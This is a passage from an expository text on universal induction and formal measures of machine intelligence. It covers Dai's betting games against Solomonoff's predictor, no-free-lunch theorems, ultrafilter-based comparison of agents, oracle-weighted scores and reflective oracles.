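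The same applies to run lengths such as 2·BB(2^n) + 1 or 3·BB(2^n)² + 4, and in general to any that a program shorter than 100 bits can calculate from the earlier runs. When the 0 does arrive, its position is too complex for M to predict, so the player has bet on 1 and misses the large payoff as well. If every run contains at least one round that one of these short programs picks out, "always bet 1" gains at least 2^(−100) per run and its lead grows without limit. The lead grows very slowly, though, because there are fewer than 2^100 such programs, so the player loses less than 1 per run on the rounds they pick out.

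This argument's weak point is its assumption that M keeps making the same mistakes. A 0 never appears after exactly 2·BB(2^n) ones, and M can learn this from experience. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's result on partly regular sequences implies that the version of M whose probabilities add up to 1 eventually gives a 0 at that position a probability below 2^(−100). The same holds for any other position that a program can recognise when the run reaches it. Some short programs may take too long to output their positions, and the result does not cover those. Dai's conclusion may therefore be true, but he did not prove that the losses continue forever.

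### A sequence with shorter runs

Dai anticipated the objection that M's losses in this game become extremely rare, because the runs grow so quickly. He therefore suggested replacing the busy beaver numbers with a sequence S(n) that grows much more slowly. S(n+1) is the smallest integer that no program of up to 100 bits can calculate from S(1), …, S(n). A 0 therefore never appears in a position that such a program picks out, so every bet on 0 there fails.

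We can prove that the runs stay fairly short. All valid programs share a total probability of 1, and each program of up to 100 bits takes up at least 2^(−100) of it, so there are at most 2^100 such programs. Each can rule out only one integer, so the smallest remaining integer cannot be much above 2^100. Dai gave a looser limit, S(n) + 2^101, and described the sequence as slowly increasing.

But if the bet on 1 still pays 2^(−100), the runs are now too short for "always bet 1" to win. Programs shorter than 100 bits take up more than 2^(−100) each, so there are somewhat fewer than 2^100 programs. "Always bet 1" therefore earns less than 1 per run, while "always bet 0" earns exactly 1. Requiring each run to be longer than the last, as Dai seems to have intended, doesn't help. A player could then bet on 1 until the run is as long as the previous one, and then on 0. This player places fewer than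 2^100 bets on 0 before winning 1, and so also beats "always bet 1" in every run.

The example can easily be repaired by requiring that no program of up to 200 bits can specify S(n+1), while the bet on 1 still pays 2^(−100). A program needs only a little more than 150 bits to specify any number of up to 150 bits, so the definition excludes all of those numbers and every run is at least 2^150 symbols long. "Always bet 1" now earns at least 2^50 per run, against 1 for "always bet 0". If we drop the requirement that the runs keep getting longer, no run is much longer than 2^200 symbols, so the zeros never become much rarer than one in 2^200.

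Even the repaired version doesn't prove that M's losses grow without limit. M may still learn to ignore the tempting positions. The definition also excludes only programs up to a certain length, so a longer program might generate the whole sequence. If one does, M will eventually learn to predict the zeros and win the large payoffs. S(n) answers the objection that M's mistakes must become vanishingly rare, but only if M keeps making them.

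### Probabilities written as symbols

Dai concluded more generally from the betting game that a computable reasoner can use an uncomputable distribution, as long as it only has to compare options. The definition of the sequence gives the human player a probability of 1 or 0 for every symbol, but no program can calculate all these probabilities. The player can still prove that "always bet 1" pays more than "always bet 0".

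Dai's bet that pays BB(101) with probability 1/BB(100) shows how such a comparison works. Its expected payoff is BB(101)/BB(100), which we can prove is greater than 1. An extra state can make the longest-running 100-state machine that halts run for one more step, so BB(101) is at least BB(100) + 1. The bet is therefore better than a sure payoff of 1.

The bettor could write the probability as "1/BB(100)" but could not give a usable decimal. Dai thought it reasonable to count this as a genuine belief. He argued that if a predictor may state its forecasts in such notation, the log-loss theorem no longer guarantees that M does about as well, because the theorem covers only forecasts that a program can calculate.

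The theorem still covers a single number such as 1/BB(100), because every integer has a program that prints it. For BB(100), the program can store the table of the longest-running machine in less than 2,000 bits, run the machine and count its steps. Nobody knows which machine that is, but the program exists and M includes it. For BB(2^100), which Dai used in a later exchange, the shortest program has roughly 10^32 bits, although a human can write the number in a few symbols, so the theorem applies but guarantees nothing useful. It stops applying only if the forecaster has an endless series of such beliefs, as in the betting game.

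Yudkowsky asked whether the idea was to allow inconsistent probabilities. Abram Demski suggested that the distributions were consistent but incompletely specified, because the reasoner's logic can prove only some facts about them. Demski also found it hard to see how a reasoner could act on payoffs whose values it does not know. In Dai's examples, the reasoner can choose by proving that one option is better. But Dai admitted that there will generally be pairs of options with no such proof, and that choosing between them would require a theory of mathematical uncertainty, which he did not have.

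Dai noticed that Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that starts with some strategy and rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement, already worked in a similar way. Dai wanted a machine that would also accept changes that are only likely to be improvements. He also objected that Schmidhuber's design starts with fixed axioms about the environment, and that nobody knew how to express as an axiom that the environment probably has a short mathematical description.

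In a later exchange, Yudkowsky found part of this potentially convincing. He accepted that in a world with uncomputable physics, reasoning with logical formulas might lead to better decisions than M in some cases, though not to better predictions of sensory experience. This concession matters because an agent has to make decisions. A later list, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, still includes the question of whether M is the ideal of rational reasoning or only a good enough approximation to it.

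### Are the games fair?

In 2011, participants in another online discussion considered whether Solomonoff induction always wins, and compared three games. In the first, players state probabilities and receive the log score, so the log-loss theorem's guarantee for M applies.

In the second game, each player starts with some money and may bet any part of it on the next symbol at even odds. Someone who gives 1 a probability of 0.6 bets a fifth of their money on it. Each round multiplies a player's money by twice the probability they gave to the symbol that occurred, so after a string *x* of *n* symbols, M has 2^n · M(x) times its starting money. This is the log score in another form, so a computable rival can never be more than a fixed number of times richer than M. On the contrary sequence, with the 10-bit constant assumed above, M always keeps at least 1/1024 of its starting money. A rival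 that bets everything on 0 is bankrupt after the first 1. One that bets a tenth of its money on 0 each time has less than 1% of its starting money left after 500 zeros and 500 ones.

The third game uses Dai's error count. Players guess 0 or 1, win a dollar if they are right, lose a dollar if they are wrong, and may go into debt. M loses a dollar in every round on the contrary sequence. The winnings of "always 0" and "always 1" are opposites, so at any time at least one of them has not lost money overall.

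Several participants thought that the third game was rigged. M's probabilities converge to one half, so M is almost completely uncertain. The game still forces it to choose, and M loses because of a preference that may be as small as one in a trillion. Defenders of the game replied that life often forces a choice too, which is a fair point because an agent must act even when it is almost indifferent.

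M would do much better on the contrary sequence if it guessed randomly, choosing 1 with exactly the probability it gives to 1. The sequence depends on M's probabilities but not on the outcomes of its random choices, so M's expected number of correct guesses out of *n* is at least *n*/2 − 3.5, again with the 10-bit constant. However, random guessing does worse on ordinary sequences. If 80% of the symbols are ones in no particular order, always guessing 1 is right 80% of the time, while guessing 1 with probability 0.8 is right only 68% of the time.

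One participant proposed choosing at random among computable strategies, such as "always 0" and "always bet 1", instead of among symbols, and giving more weight to strategies that have done well so far. The participant claimed that this method would come within a constant of the best computable strategy in any game with limited payoffs where each choice affects only the current round. But the gap can grow in proportion to √n. On *n* tosses of a fair coin, every player expects *n*/2 right guesses, while the better of "always 0" and "always 1" averages about 0.4·√n more. The standard guarantees for such methods limit the shortfall to a multiple of √n, so the loss per round shrinks to zero. Much of M's poor performance in these games therefore comes from always taking the option that its forecasts favour, and a player can avoid that without any uncomputable beliefs.

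Another objection was that the third game counts equally against every method that makes definite guesses, because each has its own contrary sequence. The third game therefore gives no reason to prefer a competitor to M, whereas the first game favours M over computable predictors. One reply was that an argument against all such methods can still be correct, and that no method should be called the winner of every game.

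Yudkowsky's defence was that adversarial sequences are exceptional. He thought a method that forecasts well should generally make good decisions too, except in environments designed by something more intelligent than itself. The participant who had set out the three games found this persuasive but incomplete. Calling such environments rare requires a weighting of all possible environments, including the uncomputable ones, and the participant knew of no such weighting.

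## Counting all environments equally

The most obvious way to weight all environments, including the uncomputable ones, is to weight them equally. Choosing an environment by fair coin tosses does this, but every policy then has the same average, so the weighting can't be used to rank agents. A majority vote over environments can rank agents without weights, but only by using a rule that nobody can write down.

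### An environment filled in by coin tosses

Suppose an agent has two actions, L and R, and its only feedback is a reward of 0 or 1. A deterministic environment is then a table with one entry for each finite sequence of actions. The entry for L is the reward for starting with L, and the entry for LR is the reward for then taking R. We can choose an environment without favouring any by tossing a fair coin to set each entry.

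The table is infinite, so each environment has weight zero, but sets of environments can have positive weight. Environments with a 1 at L have half of the total weight, and those with a 1 at both L and LR have a quarter. In general, fixing *k* entries gives a set of weight 2^(−k).

Every policy has the same average under this measure. In cycle *i* the agent receives the entry for its first *i* actions, which it cannot have seen before because every earlier cycle used a shorter sequence. The coin flip for that entry is therefore independent of everything the agent has seen and of the action it has just chosen. The expected reward in each cycle is one half, and so is the average value, whatever the discount. This holds for agents whose actions change what happens next, including agents that learn or randomise and uncomputable agents.

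With only two rounds, the table has two entries for the first round and four for the second, so there are 2^6 = 64 environments. The policy "always L" uses only the entries L and LL. In 16 environments both entries are 1, in 32 exactly one is, and in the other 16 neither is. The policy's average total reward is (16 · 2 + 32 · 1)/64 = 1.

A more flexible policy starts with L, repeats it after a reward of 1, and switches to R after a 0. It earns 1 in the first round in 32 environments, and in 16 of these it earns another 1 from the entry LL. In the other 32 environments, it earns 0 in the first round and then uses the entry LR, which gives a reward of 1 in half of them. Its total is therefore also 2 in 16 environments, 1 in 32 environments, and 0 in 16 environments. The remaining six deterministic policies have the same totals.

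The two policies can still earn different totals in individual environments. If the first reward is 0, one policy repeats L and the other switches to R, so their totals differ if the entries LL and LR differ. Each policy beats the other in 8 environments, and they tie in the other 48. Any two deterministic policies beat each other in equally many environments, over any number of rounds, because once their actions differ they never use the same entry again.

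### Almost nothing but noise

Computable environments have a total weight of zero, because there are only countably many of them and each has weight zero. Almost all the weight goes to tables with no pattern. There are fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than *n* − 20 bits, so fewer than one in a million of the possible strings of *n* entries can be produced by a program that short. So in nearly every environment, past rewards contain no usable information about later ones.

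Environments like HeavenHell, where the first action can rule out all later reward, also have a total weight of zero. An action sequence leads into such a trap only if all of the infinitely many entries after it are 0, which has probability zero. Since there are only countably many action sequences, the probability that any of them leads into a trap is also zero. However, agents do no better on average as a result.

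Filling in the table beforehand is equivalent to tossing a fair coin in each cycle and ignoring the agent's actions. A very short program can describe this coin-tossing environment. Almost all environments in the class are uncomputable, but their average is easy to calculate because the agent's actions don't affect it.

### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a similar result for search algorithms, which evaluate an unknown function at one point after another to find, for example, its lowest value. If there are finitely many points and possible values, there are finitely many functions, and averaged over all of them, any two algorithms are equally likely to obtain any given series of values. An algorithm that climbs hills to find the maximum therefore does no better on average than one that descends them. The theorem counts only evaluations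 of new points, just as an agent in the coin-toss environments never uses the same entry twice. The algorithm chooses which points to evaluate, but its choices do not change the function.

Similar theorems apply to classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to predict the labels of other items. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains them by pairing each distribution on which a classifier does well with an inverse distribution on which it does badly. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) considers functions that label each of the 128 strings of seven bits with 0 or 1. Any learner's error rate on unseen strings is one half when averaged over all 2^128 of these functions. This holds even for a learner restricted to simple functions, which beats chance on simple targets.

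*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves results about predictors without using any weights. Suppose a predictor guesses each next bit of an infinite binary sequence, and succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. After the last mistake, its guesses match the rest of the sequence, so the bits up to that mistake determine the whole sequence. Those bits form a finite string, and there are only countably many finite strings, so every predictor, computable or not, succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

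If a predictor is allowed infinitely many mistakes, as long as their share falls to zero, the set of sequences on which it succeeds is also uncountable. Belot shows that these sequences are still rare in a topological sense, using a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence. One player can always make the predictor fail by adding long enough blocks of bits that contradict its guesses, so that the share of mistakes keeps returning to a high level. These results don't require weighting the environments, but they don't produce a ranking of predictors, because every predictor's successes are rare in the same sense.

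### The case for preferring simplicity

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) objected to the equal weights. Even if the sky has been blue for a thousand years, a uniform distribution over its possible sequences of colours makes green as likely as blue tomorrow. They instead weighted functions by a version of Solomonoff's M. They proved that, under this weighting, some classifier has an average error below one half if it knows the labels of all but a fixed number of items and the total number of items is large enough.

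Their classifier guesses 1 for all the remaining items if every label it has seen is 1. The function that always gives 1 has a short description, so its weight never falls below a fixed positive value, however many items there are. As the number of items grows, the combined weight of the functions that give 1 on every labelled item but not on all the others shrinks to zero. The classifier therefore has an advantage in this case, and in other cases it can use a constant guess that does no worse than chance on average. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak" because it doesn't require the advantage to be large.

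They obtained a more useful guarantee for a classifier that picks the simplest function consistent with the labels it has seen. If the right function has a complexity of 500 bits, and the classifier sees 100,000 labels chosen at random from a million, its error on the rest is at most about 1%, leaving aside some constants. The guarantee depends on the random choice. Suppose the items are the 16 four-bit strings in numerical order, and each label is the string's first bit. A classifier that sees only the first eight labels sees only zeros, so it guesses 0 for the rest and is wrong every time.

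These results cover classifiers, not agents that affect their environment. Lattimore and Hutter note that unequal weights do not always make agents' average performance differ. Suppose we draw a number *p* uniformly between 0 and 1 and fill in each entry of a reward table with 1 with probability *p*. After ten rewards of 1 in a row, the next reward is 1 with probability 11/12, so a predictor can learn from the past. But this probability is the same for both actions, so every policy still averages one half. To rank agents, we need weights under which past rewards can show that one action is better than another.

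*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls the assumption behind equal weights absurd for the real world, where we expect the next raven to be black after seeing many black ones. It also discusses the objection, known since Hume, that this defence of induction is circular because it relies on patterns in past experience. The absurdity is a good reason not to adopt the coin-toss measure, but no number of black ravens or other evidence would change the mind of someone who sincerely held it, because they would still consider the next observation independent of all the earlier ones.

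### Equal numbers of what?

The result also depends on what we count equally, because the coin tosses could supply the bits of a program instead of the entries of a table. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) describes its simplicity-based weighting as a uniform prior over programs. Fair coin tosses therefore favour simple environments when they generate a program, but not when they generate the table directly.

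The same problem can arise even when a single number describes each environment. In the Two Coins Game from the first section, the agent guesses the number of heads. If we spread the weight evenly over θ, the probability that a coin lands heads, "always guess 1" and "always guess 2" both average one third. But we could equally well describe each game by θ², the probability of two heads. If we spread the weight evenly over θ² instead, "always guess 1" still averages one third but "always guess 2" averages one half, so one policy is now better even though the class of games is the same.

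*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) gives equal weight to finite-state machines, which have a limited number of internal states and respond based only on the current state and the agent's latest action. It proves that if no machine ever returns to an earlier state, every agent's average equals the mean of the possible rewards, even though the agent's actions affect what happens next. The proof pairs machines that differ in only one reward. The two machines behave identically until the agent reaches that reward, so the agent can't prepare for one value rather than the other.

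The result fails if states can repeat. For example, a machine with a single state always gives the same reward for L and the same reward for R. There are four such machines, because each reward can be 0 or 1. Over two rounds, "always L" has an average total of 1, but the policy that starts with L and switches after a 0 averages 1.25. It earns 2 in both machines that reward L, 1 in the machine that rewards only R, and 0 in the machine that rewards neither. Both policies averaged 1 over the 64 tables.

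Hibbard defends the ban on repeated states by citing the second law of thermodynamics, which he thinks prevents the universe from returning to exactly the same state. He still concludes that a useful score needs weights that let agents predict the future from the past. He also notes that several machines can behave identically, so counting machines gives more weight to behaviours that many machines share.

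Fixed policies can have equal averages even when states repeat. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers agents whose policy assigns an action to each state, and spreads weight evenly over the possible probabilities of moving between states. If the reward is not the same in every state, each policy is uniquely optimal in an equal share of the environments. The proof swaps the effects of two policies' actions in every state where they differ, which turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where the other is. With three states and two actions there are eight such policies, so learning which one is optimal provides three bits of information about the environment. In the one-state machines, "always L" and "always R" also have equal averages, and only a policy that responds to its rewards does better.

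### Proportions of an infinite list

We could count the environments in which agent A beats agent B instead of averaging rewards. In a finite class this gives a definite proportion, but in an infinite class the proportion can depend on the order in which the environments are listed. Suppose A wins in every odd-numbered environment and B in every even-numbered one. A's share of the first *n* environments then approaches one half as *n* grows. If we rearrange the same environments so that the list repeats two that A wins followed by one that B wins, A's share approaches two thirds. Other orders can make it approach any value from 0 to 1.

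A's share may also never converge. If A wins the first environment, B the next two, A the next four and so on, doubling each time, A's share keeps moving between about two thirds and one third. An uncountable class cannot be listed, so it has no such proportion.

### Voting with ultrafilters

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proposed treating environments as voters. He considers deterministic agents, which may affect their environments, and an infinite list of deterministic environments in which every agent's total reward is finite. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more in it, or for a tie. An ultrafilter, a device from mathematical logic, then determines which sets of environments count as majorities. It must meet four conditions:

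- The empty set is not a majority.
- A majority remains one if we add more environments.
- For any set, either the set or its complement, which contains all the other environments, is a majority.
- The environments that two majorities have in common also form a majority.

The fourth condition, that the overlap of two majorities is also a majority, can fail in an ordinary election, where two majorities of 60% may share only 20% of the voters. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the condition prevents circular rankings. Suppose agents A, B and C earn 3, 2 and 1 in one environment, 1, 3 and 2 in a second, and 2, 1 and 3 in a third. By ordinary majority, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. With an ultrafilter, if A beats B in one majority and B beats C in another, then A beats C throughout their overlap, which is also a majority.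 For any two agents, exactly one of three outcomes holds in a majority of environments: the first is better, the second is better, or they are tied.

In a finite class, these conditions force one environment to decide every vote. Alexander relates this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that if the electorate is finite, every voting rule that meets certain reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. A single environment is a poor test because, for any agent, a second agent can earn the same reward in it by playing a memorised list of actions and ignoring everything it observes.

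An infinite class also allows non-principal ultrafilters, in which no single environment is a majority. By the third condition, the environments left after removing any one are a majority. Applying the fourth condition repeatedly extends this to removing any finite number. Now suppose A beats B in a majority of environments, and we change the results in finitely many environments. The unchanged part of A's majority is still a majority, so A still wins. Alexander criticises the Legg-Hutter score because environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine it. There are only finitely many of these, so they have no influence under a non-principal ultrafilter.

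An ultrafilter in effect gives every set of environments a weight of 0 or 1. A non-principal ultrafilter gives each environment on the list weight 0 but the whole list weight 1. Ordinary weights cannot do this, because the weight of the whole list would have to equal the sum of the individual weights, which is 0. An ultrafilter's weights have to add up only over finitely many disjoint sets.

### What the votes imply about agents

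The conditions are simple enough for Alexander to prove general results about combined agents. In his model, the agent receives an observation before its first action. He combines A and B into a team that acts like A if the first observation is an even number and like B if it is odd. If A beats A′ and B beats B′, the team of A and B beats the team of A′ and B′. This holds because either the environments with an even first observation or those with an odd one are a majority. If the even ones are, the team of A and B acts like A in a majority of environments and the other team acts like A′, so the team of A and B wins.

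Averages do not have this property. Suppose even and odd starts have equal weight. A has value 0.4 after an even start and 0.9 after an odd one, B has 0.9 after an even start and 0.4 after an odd one, and A′ and B′ always have 0.5. A and B each average 0.65, so they beat A′ and B′. But their team uses A after even starts and B after odd ones, so it averages only 0.4, while the team of A′ and B′ averages 0.5.

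Alexander also proves that a team of this kind always ties with one of its members, which reveals a weakness of the votes. If A does well only after even starts and B only after odd starts, their team does well in every environment. But if the even starts are a majority, the team only ties with A, and its success in the other environments does not affect the result.

Another result concerns agents that stop trying once they have earned a certain total *r*. Suppose no single reward exceeds 1 and an agent can always skip a turn for a reward of 0. If A beats B, and B would tie with a version of itself that stops at *r*, then A can stop at *r* + 1 and still beat B. An agent that stops early can beat its original version only if rewards can be negative, because the original may then lose what it has earned. Alexander concludes from this that a comparison of agents should depend on how much risk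 we are willing to accept.

The size of a victory also has no effect on the votes, so an advantage of 10,000 counts as much as one of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that one can multiply all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 without changing it in any other way. But ignoring size also means that an agent can win the vote even if it gains very little in each environment where it does better and loses heavily in the rest.

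### The cost of choosing an ultrafilter

Non-principal ultrafilters exist, but every proof of this is non-constructive. Logicians have shown that nobody can exhibit a concrete example, so nobody can use one to determine the winner of a close comparison. Alexander accepts that his comparators are purely theoretical and suggests that they partly vindicate scholars who think intelligence cannot be defined.

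The choice of ultrafilter is also not unique. If A wins in the odd-numbered environments and B in the even-numbered ones, some non-principal ultrafilters favour A and others B. They all agree only if the same outcome occurs in all but finitely many environments. Alexander considers this freedom an advantage, since different ultrafilters can represent different kinds of intelligence, or different attitudes to risk and delayed reward. But nobody can fully describe a non-principal ultrafilter, so others can't inspect those attitudes as they could with a list of weights.

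The method extends to uncountable classes. Alexander's original comparators use a countable list, which may contain some uncomputable environments but not all of them. Alexander and Pedersen define an ultrafilter directly on any set of environments, including environments with random responses. Non-principal ultrafilters exist on every infinite set. The environments need not be computable, but every agent must have a definite total reward in each of them.

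However, under some non-principal ultrafilters on an uncountable class, the uncomputable environments never affect the result. We can construct one by taking a non-principal ultrafilter on the computable environments and calling a subset of the whole class a majority if the computable environments in it form a majority under that ultrafilter. This construction meets all four conditions.

We can rule this out by requiring every set of weight 1 under the coin-toss measure to be a majority. Such ultrafilters exist, and under them the computable environments never affect the result. But in an endless game with discounted rewards, "always L" and "always R" each win in half of the environments by weight under the coin-toss measure, and ties have weight zero. One of them must still win under the ultrafilter. If we swap the names of the two actions throughout, we get another ultrafilter that meets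 the same requirement, and under it the other one wins.

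## Weighting environments by descriptions that use oracles

Equal weights give every policy the same average, while the Legg-Hutter weights give no weight to environments that have no program. A compromise is to keep the preference for short descriptions but let the describing programs query an oracle. Some uncomputable environments then receive positive weight, and the class average can still rank agents. But for any oracle, some environments that we can clearly define remain outside the class.

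### A score for each oracle

Let O be an oracle, such as the halting oracle, and let K^O(μ) be the length of the shortest program that describes the environment μ on a universal machine that can query O. The score uses the Legg-Hutter formula with K^O in place of K:

Υ^O(π) = Σ 2^(−K^O(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments computable with O.

The sum converges to at most 1 because we can again require that no valid program is the beginning of another.

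A program can ignore the oracle, so K^O(μ) is at most K(μ) plus a constant, the length of the instructions that make the oracle machine imitate the ordinary one. If the constant is 10 bits, every computable environment keeps at least 1/1024 of its Legg-Hutter weight. Some environments gain a great deal of weight, such as one that rewards the agent for reciting the digits of BB(2^100). Its shortest ordinary program has roughly 10^32 bits, but a short program with a halting oracle can calculate the number.

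The game in which the agent guesses whether program *n* halts is uncomputable, so it has no weight in the Legg-Hutter score. With a halting oracle, a short program can run the game by querying the oracle about program *n* and comparing the answer with the agent's guess. If that program has 200 bits, the game's weight is at least 2^(−200). An agent that runs each program for a while before guessing now scores higher on this game than one that always guesses "never halts". The score also applies to agents whose actions affect what happens next, and the agents themselves may be uncomputable.

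### Programs that revise their output

We can get much of the same descriptive power without an oracle if we let programs run forever and correct what they have printed. Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), compared three kinds of machine. A monotone machine can never change its output. An enumerable output machine can change it only to a string that comes later in dictionary order, such as from 0110 to 0111. A general machine can make any changes, and its program describes a sequence if each digit eventually stops changing. The length of an object's shortest program on each kind of machine gives three complexities, and up to constants,

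K(general) ≤ K(enumerable output) ≤ K(monotone).

The first *n* digits of Chaitin's constant Ω show how large the differences can be. A monotone machine needs a program of about *n* bits to print these digits. An enumerable output machine can keep the running total from the orb example and print its first *n* digits, correcting them as more programs halt. The total never falls, so each correction moves the string later in dictionary order, and the digits eventually settle on the correct values. The program only has to specify *n*, which takes a multiple of log *n* bits. Schmidhuber also constructed strings for which an enumerable output machine needs about *n* bits but a general machine needs only a multiple of log *n*.

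The infinite sequences that general machines can describe are exactly those that a program can compute with a halting oracle. For example, a general machine can describe the answers to the halting problem by printing a 0 for each program and changing it to a 1 if the program halts. Schmidhuber imagined a universe that uses these answers as its source of apparent randomness. Its history has a finite description, although no program can print it without making corrections.

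Schmidhuber assigns weights to complete histories rather than to environments that respond to an agent, so his results concern prediction. For enumerable output machines, he proved that a single distribution dominates all others of a corresponding kind, as well as Solomonoff's M. But his paper also includes Hutter's proof that no such distribution exists among those that general machines can approximate, so a mixture that dominates all of these must lie outside their class. General machines also can't always determine whether a program's output will settle, so they can't separate the valid descriptions from the invalid ones.

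In the 2009 discussion, Demski named Schmidhuber's distribution over descriptions as one that dominates M. He acknowledged that this distribution is not even limit computable, which might make M the best we can do. But he thought a computer could partially approximate it by proving, for as many descriptions as possible, that their output settles.

### Why the best agent lies outside the class

The agent with the highest Υ^O is a version of AIXI that plans with the same weights. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine, and their proof still works if every machine can query O.

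Suppose the best agent's policy were computable with O. Then a program with O could run an adversarial environment that gives a reward of 0 while the agent follows this policy, and 1 in every cycle after the agent first departs from it. This environment has a positive weight, say one in a million. The agent follows its policy, so it always receives a reward of 0. AIXI's forecasts converge on the truth along its own history, so its expected future value eventually falls below one in a million.

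The adversarial environment has matched every reward so far, so its share of the agent's mixture is still at least one in a million. If the agent departed from its policy, it would receive a reward of 1 forever in this environment. Departing therefore has an expected value of at least one millionth, more than the agent expects from following its policy. This contradicts the assumption that the policy is optimal.

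The agents are not much harder to compute than their environments. A version of AIXI that comes within a small margin of the best value is limit computable, and a program with a halting oracle can compute any limit computable function. The class for the halting oracle therefore includes environments that contain a near-optimal AIXI, for example as an opponent in a game. But the best agent for this larger class requires a stronger oracle, and the same is true at each higher level.

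Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide for practical research. The best agent for the halting-oracle class is not limit computable. If it were, a program with a halting oracle could compute it, which the argument above rules out.

### Reflective oracles

A class meant to include worlds with other agents as capable as the one we are scoring should contain its own best agent. Game theorists have a similar problem, called the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993. The problem is to find a class of strategies that also contains a player's best responses when the player is uncertain which strategies from the class the others use.

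Small classes can meet this condition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One small class contains the strategies that cooperate until some round *t*, or forever, but always defect after either player has defected. If a player is uncertain which of these strategies the opponent is using, the best response is also in the class. But this solution works only for a single, known game.

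A much larger class appears in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025). It contains all computable strategies, along with the best strategies for every reasonable set of weights over the class. The construction uses a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. A query specifies a machine T, an input *x*, a symbol and a probability *p*. T may itself query the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if T, given *x*, outputs the symbol with probability greater than *p*, and no if the probability is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

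These random answers avoid the contradiction in Turing's proof. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting A is above one half, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. If the oracle always returned yes, the machine would never output A, so the answer would be wrong. If it always returned no, the machine would always output A, so that answer would also be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes or no with equal probability, the machine outputs A with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

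If T sometimes runs forever without producing a symbol, a reflective oracle divides the missing probability among the possible symbols and answers as though T always produced one. For a machine that never produces a symbol, any division is acceptable, so the answers don't show whether the machine halts, as a halting oracle's would.

With a reflective oracle, one machine can work out another's output probabilities by halving the range of possible values with each query, so ten queries narrow it to a width of 1/1024. The machine can therefore compute a mixture of all machines with the oracle and a best policy for that mixture. If two actions are exactly tied, the oracle's answer may lead to either, and both are optimal. Ties therefore don't make the policy harder to compute, whereas they do for ordinary AIXI.

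The adversarial environment also loses its advantage, because it can calculate the probability of each action but can't predict which one a randomising agent will take. If it punishes the likelier action, the agent can make both actions equally likely, as the machine in the example does with A and B.

Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a halting oracle is strong enough to simulate them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out that AIXI with such a reflective oracle is no harder to compute than its environments, and that a program can approximate it. They also show that prediction can fail when an agent's actions come from outside its class. Their example is an ordinary mixture that predicts actions and rewards together, in an environment where each reward copies the latest action. For some uncomputable sequences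 of actions, the probability that the mixture gives to the correct rewards shrinks to zero. They do not know whether an agent that plans with this mixture would ever choose such a sequence.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Its class contains all computable universes, and each universe includes the agent. Universes with several similar agents have shorter descriptions than those with dissimilar agents, so they receive more weight. These weights would be difficult to use in a class average, because a fair comparison of two policies requires the same weights on environments for both, and here each weight applies to an agent and its environment together.

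The choice of reflective oracle determines which uncomputable environments are in the class. We can include any one uncomputable environment by choosing an oracle that assigns that environment's probabilities to a machine that never produces an output. But there are only countably many machines, so no single oracle can include every environment. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the class contains the game of guessing which programs halt.

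### The alien black box

In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) told a story to show what is wrong with using any fixed kind of computer. Aliens tell humanity that some physical laws are uncomputable, and offer to sell black boxes that work as halting oracles and answer one question per hour. They provide a free sample that nobody may open. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no evidence against the claim. An artificial intelligence that protects Earth from fraud then forbids the sale. It uses Solomonoff's weights, so it gives halting oracles a probability of zero and concludes that the box's correct answers were luck.

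Allowing the programs in the mixture to use a halting oracle would fix this case, but the aliens could then offer a box that solves the halting problem for those programs. Dai observed that for any type of computer, the weights based on it give zero probability to all more powerful types. He thought that a good account of induction should assign such devices a very low probability rather than zero.

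The story is less damaging if we only want predictions. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* described a computable strategy for using the box. If the box's output is "never halts", the strategy predicts that the program will keep running. If the output is "halts", the strategy gives each further step a small probability of being the last. M includes this strategy and would learn to rely on it if it worked.

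M can even predict the box's answers fairly well, losing at most about 60 bits plus a constant on the first million programs. A hypothesis that describes the box as a true oracle would lose nothing, so a million correct answers would favour it over M by at most that amount.

This defence does not work for a class average. M can forecast well in a world it gives zero weight, but an agent's performance in that world does not affect the agent's score.

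### Descriptions in set theory

To avoid moving to ever more powerful types of computer, Dai proposed measuring complexity in the language of set theory. An object's complexity is then the length of its shortest description in that language, even if no computer can construct the object. Each description of length *l* adds n^(−l) to the object's weight, where *n* is the number of symbols in the alphabet.

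As with programs, the total is finite only if no description is the beginning of another. Ending every description with a special end marker ensures this. Suppose there are nine ordinary symbols besides the marker. There are 9^l strings of *l* ordinary symbols followed by the marker, each with weight 10^(−(l+1)), so together they weigh 0.1 · 0.9^l. Summed over all lengths, this gives 1. Leaving out the strings that describe nothing reduces the total.

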